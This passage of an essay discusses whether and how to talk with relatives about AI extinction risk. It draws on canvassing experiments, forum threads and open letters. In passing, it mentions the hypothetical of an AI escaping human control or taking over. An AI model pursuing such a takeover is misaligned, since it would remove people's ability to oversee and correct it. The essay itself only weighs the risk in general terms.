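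Häggström was still unsure how to handle the sympathy. Accepting it first might help, since the friend is responding to something true. A reply such as "Thanks, it does get me down sometimes. Do you think I'm wrong about it?" invites the friend to disagree and leads to the question Häggström wanted to discuss.

### What experiments on conversation have found

The best evidence on listening comes from deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and exchanges personal stories with a voter. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) studied 501 voters in South Florida. Some talked with a canvasser about transgender people for about ten minutes, and the others talked about recycling. Canvassers asked the first group about a time when someone had judged them for being different. Warmth towards transgender people rose by about 10 points on a survey scale called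 a "feeling thermometer", and the effect lasted at least three months.

Kalla and Broockman then ran three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, some voters had the full conversation and others heard only the arguments and corrections of common misconceptions.

| Experiment | What voters got | Average effect (d) |
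|---|---|---|
| Immigration, at the door | Stories and arguments | 0.08 |
| Immigration, at the door | Arguments only | 0.02, could be chance |
| Transgender people, at the door | Stories and arguments | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, by phone | Stories and arguments | 0.04 |

Here d measures the effect against the normal spread of people's views. An effect of 0.08 is small. A randomly chosen voter from the full-conversation group would have a more favourable view than one from the comparison group about 52% of the time. The averages include people who ended the conversation almost at once, so the effect on those who stayed was somewhat larger. The effect on views about immigration lasted at least four months, while arguments alone had no detectable effect.

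The full conversation also included stories, so listening may not explain the result. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues tested the two separately in *Listen for a change?* (2025). Trained canvassers had video calls of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The study varied whether canvassers told a story about an immigrant and, independently, whether they practised careful, non-judgemental listening. The story changed attitudes, and the change was still there five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser, but the story worked just as well without it.

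So the LessWrong advice to listen may be right for a different reason from the one its author gives. A speaker who listens learns which question to answer, and people like being listened to, but there is little sign that being listened to makes them easier to persuade.

Facts can also persuade when they address the listener's own reasons. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI answered people's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by about 9 points among people with low trust in AI and about 12 among those with high trust, a difference that could be chance. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. This supports answering the listener's actual question. But an AI can produce relevant evidence on almost anything within seconds, which a friend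 or relative usually can't. Conspiracy theories are also usually claims about the past that records can contradict, while no record can settle whether a future AI will escape human control.

The Harvard talk is closer to the subject. Among the 15 people who had known little about AI risk, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. These results fit the idea that newcomers lack information, but they don't show that the information in the talk was right. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

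Deep canvassing may not carry over to AI risk. The canvassers wanted to change how voters felt about a group of people. Kalla and Broockman's later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), found support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone in that group. No one has lived through an AI catastrophe. A speaker could describe how they came to worry, but that story is about the speaker and may prompt the same sympathy that frustrated Häggström.

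The canvassers were also better prepared than most relatives. The organisations in the immigration experiment spent about six weeks trying out questions on other voters. They found, among other things, that asking voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion worked better than asking about a time when they had shown it to someone else. Canvassers also have no history with the voter, while a father may remember his daughter's last three causes or still think of her as a child. But she will see him again, so the better opinion he forms of her when she listens may be worth having even if he never changes his mind about AI.

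## Should you raise the subject at all, and how plainly?

Some people who take AI risk seriously think these conversations are a mistake. In a LessWrong thread for basic questions about AI safety, someone asked how to make acquaintances care, whether it was wrong to "doom speak" to strangers, and whether to call themselves "mildly concerned" when they were far from fine. A commenter asked why they wanted people "who presumably have lives to live" to care at all. The commenter thought that warning everybody about AIDS or polluted groundwater helps because each person can be careful. But they thought AI was more like nuclear war, which a few people work on full time, so "telling your mother-in-law that the world is doomed isn't going to help".

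The asker said that building superintelligence is a grab for power, so people should get a say in it, and that an artist can describe a good future as well as an engineer can. The asker added that politicians care more when voters do, and ended with a more personal answer: "I get bummed out when nobody knows what I'm talking about."

### What can a mother-in-law do?

The events of 2026 are evidence against the idea that only specialists matter. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jacob Coxon's warning in September was hardly new. Jan Leike had posted a similar warning when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, but it drew 6.1 million views, a small fraction of Coxon's. This time, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, at the other end of US politics, had proposed a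 ban on superintelligence.

Lichtenberg thinks the public was more willing to listen because it had already turned against data centres. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. In November, voters sided against the industry on almost every ballot measure about data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

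So a mother-in-law can do something. But people who vote against a data centre may be thinking of their electricity bills, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Public opinion matters, but one more convinced relative changes very little, which is a reason not to spoil her birthday by raising the subject.

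### The comparison with evangelism

One person who responded to Häggström's account of his sympathetic friends said that, from the outside, arguing for AI risk looks a lot like evangelism. In both cases, the speaker believes that an unseen power threatens everyone and that the listener needs to believe this too. Most people are kind to a friend who tries to convert them, but they don't take the belief seriously, and they gradually lose patience if the friend keeps trying.

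The comparison to evangelism fairly describes how it feels to be on the receiving end. But many evangelists think the listener's fate depends on what the listener believes. If AI risk is real, a sceptical sister is in the same danger as a convinced one, so pressing her does almost nothing to protect her. The speaker can mention the risk once and leave it there.

Another commenter in the basic-questions thread suggested waiting to be asked. They start by asking about something the other person knows well, and once learned from a supermarket worker how automation had changed the training and freedom that staff get. The commenter thinks most people eventually ask about your interests too, and that those who never do probably wouldn't have been receptive anyway.

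### When a listener is right not to be convinced

Some listeners won't change their minds however good the argument sounds. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, defends them. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who confidently rewrote ancient history, and thought he was obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals to those. He stopped going back and forth after he read other crackpots. They were just as convincing, but they couldn't all be right, since Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors.

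The reasoning behind this is sound. If false arguments in some field seem as convincing to you as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion and shouldn't change how likely you think the conclusion is. Alexander calls this epistemic learned helplessness, and thinks most people need it because otherwise any scammer or politician could talk them into anything. He is also glad that some people lack it, because only they can find out that something everybody believes is wrong.

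Alexander could rely on professors who broadly agreed, but a listener who defers to experts on AI will find Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun on opposite sides. The sensible conclusion is that some serious people think AI could be very dangerous, not that there is no risk. A LessWrong commenter therefore went too far in concluding that most people are correct to reject AI risk "no matter what you say".

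The worry in Alexander's essay applies to you as well. If you came to fear AI by reading one persuasive essay after another, you may have been convinced the way Alexander was by Velikovsky. It helps to tell the listener which parts of the argument you have checked and which you have taken on trust.

Coxon's huge audience isn't evidence that he was right either. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The sceptic Nathan Hamiel, in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and said Coxon had been breathing the factory's fumes. That is more an insult than an argument, but a relative may well suspect the same of you and your friends.

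Listeners also watch what the speaker does. One LessWrong user told their father that they didn't expect anyone to survive the next couple of decades. He was far more horrified when they later told him they weren't saving for retirement. Another user thought people were right to be wary of such claims, since they constantly hear wild claims about diets, conspiracies and get-rich-quick schemes and can't check most of them.

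### A letter home

George Rosenfeld's *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026) is an example of telling everyone at once. Rosenfeld is a deputy director at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. He had worked on AI there for two years, but the danger had begun to feel real to him only in the previous few months. When he went home for Passover, he found it hard to have normal conversations with people he loved without mentioning how much he thought their lives could change. So he wrote to his family and friends, telling them he wasn't sure it would be good for them to read the letter, but that it felt "strange, and lonely" to hold these views and not share them.

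He admits near the start that most economists and policymakers don't take his view seriously, and that he was sceptical for a long time himself. Then he explains that earlier technologies helped people work, but AI might do everything people can do, leaving them no other job to move to. It might also supply the equivalent of billions of extra scientists. He asks the reader to imagine all the change since 1500 happening in five years.

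He then discusses how soon this could happen. He concedes that AI hadn't automated many jobs and that he didn't yet find it very useful in his own work, but the trend worries him. METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps every four months more recently. He also cites revenue and investment figures, but says the trends could level off and the investment could be a bubble.

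He turns to the risks only after this. People could use AI to make engineered diseases, a small group could use it to seize power, or AI itself could take over, which he calls the most sci-fi risk of all. He thinks people will probably avoid the worst outcomes, but that the danger is likely greater than any other problem they face. He then describes the benefits, such as cures for diseases and much less poverty, and acknowledges that pursuing them conflicts with avoiding the risks. People may die of diseases that AI could have cured if the world slows down to avoid the danger of rushing, which is that it may build something it can't control.

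He doesn't ask readers to agree with him. He says anyone who is persuaded, or just intrigued, could learn more, form their own view, and think about what they would do if they became convinced. They might talk to people they know, contact a politician or even change careers. He tells those who feel overwhelmed that he still gets waves of stress and disbelief, and that he may one day cringe at how wrong he was.

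The letter takes a long time to get to misalignment, and some relatives will have stopped reading by then. But they can stop in private, and nobody has to think of a reply over dinner. The letter's account of how he changed his mind will stay relevant longer than its figures, which went out of date almost at once. It gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $9 billion at the end of 2025, but the reported figure was $45 billion by the time Coefficient Giving published the letter, about six weeks after he sent it.

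On the EA Forum, one reader said they strongly related, having recently "ruined Greek Easter". Another thought people badly needed summaries they could share, because many judge AI by what it can do now, or could do a year ago, and miss the trend. A third offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI transforming the world soon. A fourth said that talking to people who don't register the danger felt like "multiverse travel". Forum readers mostly know the argument already, so their approval is weak evidence of how a relative would take it.

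### Would this person want to know?

*AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, considers whether to tell people who can do very little with the news. Someone had asked whether it was cruel to explain what was coming to the ordinary people in their lives, and compared it to telling a dying grandmother that there probably isn't a heaven. Mowshowitz said he wouldn't lie to her if she asked, but he thought it would be cruel to bring it up if she hadn't asked and the belief wasn't harming her. With other people he leans towards openness, but he wouldn't try to change someone's mind where that wouldn't help, and he would consider whether the person would want to know.

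He wouldn't hide the risk from his children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he wouldn't tell them they may not get to grow up, because that would only distress them. His answer assumes children will first hear about the risk from their parents. Since September 2026, a child with a phone may have already heard about it, in which case it seems better to ask what they saw than to avoid the subject.

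The grandmother is an easy case because she has no decisions left to make. A healthy father of 60 might want to know, and might resent learning years later that his daughter had been frightened the whole time and said nothing. Rather than guess, she can tell him that something about her work has been worrying her and ask if he wants to hear about it. He can decline or put the conversation off.

Mowshowitz also thinks people who expect disaster should still save for retirement and have children, partly because a normal future could still happen and partly because the people who love them need them to be ready for it.

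### How plainly should you say it?

Under the student's question about their mother, one reply guessed that explaining extinction risk directly excites about 20% of people and "freaks out" the other 80%. It said people usually say that they work on safe and fair AI, and give long-term catastrophes as one example. "Freaks out" could mean that a mother becomes afraid of AI or that she starts to worry about her child's judgement. "Safe and fair AI" is fine as a first answer to an acquaintance. With a parent who keeps asking, it becomes evasive if the speaker is mainly worried about extinction, because the phrase makes the parent think of problems like biased hiring software.

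In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues for dropping euphemism altogether because listeners pick up on shame. He thinks they are more likely to take your worry seriously if you treat it as a sensible response to a serious threat than if you act embarrassed by it. He describes a dinner at which other guests tried to interest an elected official by suggesting that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

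Soares's other main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI they asked declined to comment. Soares was also promoting the book at the time, and none of these responses show how friends or family will react.

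Soares says that courage is about what you say, not how forcefully you say it. A speaker can name the danger and add "you don't have to agree with me". Some of Soares's other advice would go badly at home. He suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that the Nobel laureates and the heads of the AI companies don't. A father who is asked this is unlikely to say anything else he really thinks. He may also have a good answer, which is that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismisses the danger too.

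One commenter agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed but objected to treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it, because the listener will wonder whether you think they are an idiot and won't feel free to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" The commenter tries to signal that some claims, such as "AI is a huge deal", are easier to accept than others, such as "the AI might want to take our stuff". Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend something was obvious if they didn't think it was.

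They also disagreed about uncertainty. Soares thinks people who can't decide between a 25% and a 90% chance of disaster end up sounding vague, even though they are quite sure that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. A commenter whose estimate was nearer 25% said they couldn't honestly declare that it should all stop without saying how. They compared such a declaration to the confidence of leftists in Iran that the Shah's regime had to go, when so much depended on how it was removed.

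In a private conversation, you can speak plainly and still admit doubt. The student in the invented talk told their mother the worst and admitted they couldn't say how likely it was. The person who started the LessWrong thread would be lying if they said "I'm mildly concerned," as would someone who thinks the chance is one in ten if they said "we're all going to die."

### Is it honest to say "you will be OK"?

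A relative who believes the warning may ask whether everything will be all right. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, tried to answer that question for young people in a LessWrong post at the end of 2025, *You will be OK*. He argues that if there is some chance of doom you can't control, you should focus mostly on the other possibilities, where your choices matter. Americans and Russians lived under the threat of nuclear war for decades but got on with their lives. He suggests taking sensible precautions, as you do when you wear a seatbelt, and then putting the danger out of your mind.

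Many commenters liked the advice but not the title, which states as fact something nobody knows. One proposed "act like you will be OK". Another argued that a good outcome being likely is no reason to ignore the chance of a bad one, since people avoid smoking even though, the commenter thought, most smokers don't die of lung cancer. Barak added a note conceding that a more accurate title would have said he believed readers would most likely be OK and should usually act on that assumption.

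A young reader objected to hearing this from Barak, who had savings and a job at a leading AI company, and compared him to someone on a hill telling a seaside village not to worry about a tsunami. Barak answered that if the fear is extinction, nobody has a hill to stand on. That is true, but it doesn't help a reader who is also worried about finding work. A commenter who had worked with hospice patients said that those most at peace had usually accepted what was coming, and that telling people experts are handling it encourages denial. Another described the post as a "call to quietism" that ignored citizens' power to decide what happens.

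These criticisms weaken Barak's prediction more than his advice about how to live. A mother can tell her son that she doesn't know whether things will be fine but still wants him to finish his degree.

### Do these warnings harm people?

Warnings about AI clearly frighten some people. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's elementary school when she read AI insiders' warnings of extinction on her phone and stopped abruptly. In Tangle's *Raised By a Doomer* (2026), a reader describes being in a London park on a beautiful day with a tight throat after six months of such posts. The reader had accepted that staying informed meant being afraid. The most worrying case is in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), which describes a younger user who panicked after reading experts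 on alignment and extinction, feared for their family and lost their sense that life had meaning.

Therapists report something similar. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) cites Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly hears fears about AI, even from clients outside the tech industry. But these clients had sought help, and their fears about AI cover much more than extinction.

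It's hard to tell how much of the distress warnings cause, because people who are already anxious may take more notice of them. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, says that expert warnings may strengthen existential fears, and links such fears to a habit of expecting the worst and a low tolerance of uncertainty. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that people who are less neurotic and less lonely tend to view AI's impact more favourably. Whatever the cause, a speaker who knows a friend is lonely or prone to panic has good reason to go gently or wait.

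There is less sign of fatalism. The Harvard talk raised its audience's estimates of the risk, yet *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that 96% of those who responded afterwards thought it should be a global priority. People who had given up would have little reason to call it a priority, although agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort. Trippenbach and colleagues instead expect people to avoid the message because it reminds them of death. The student's mother may have done this when she said "Whoa!" and dropped the subject.

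Most of this evidence comes from posts, news and public events. Hearing the same thing from a friend or relative could be easier, because they can answer questions, or harder, because they are more difficult to ignore than a stranger online. A friend or relative can at least phone a few days later to ask how the person is.
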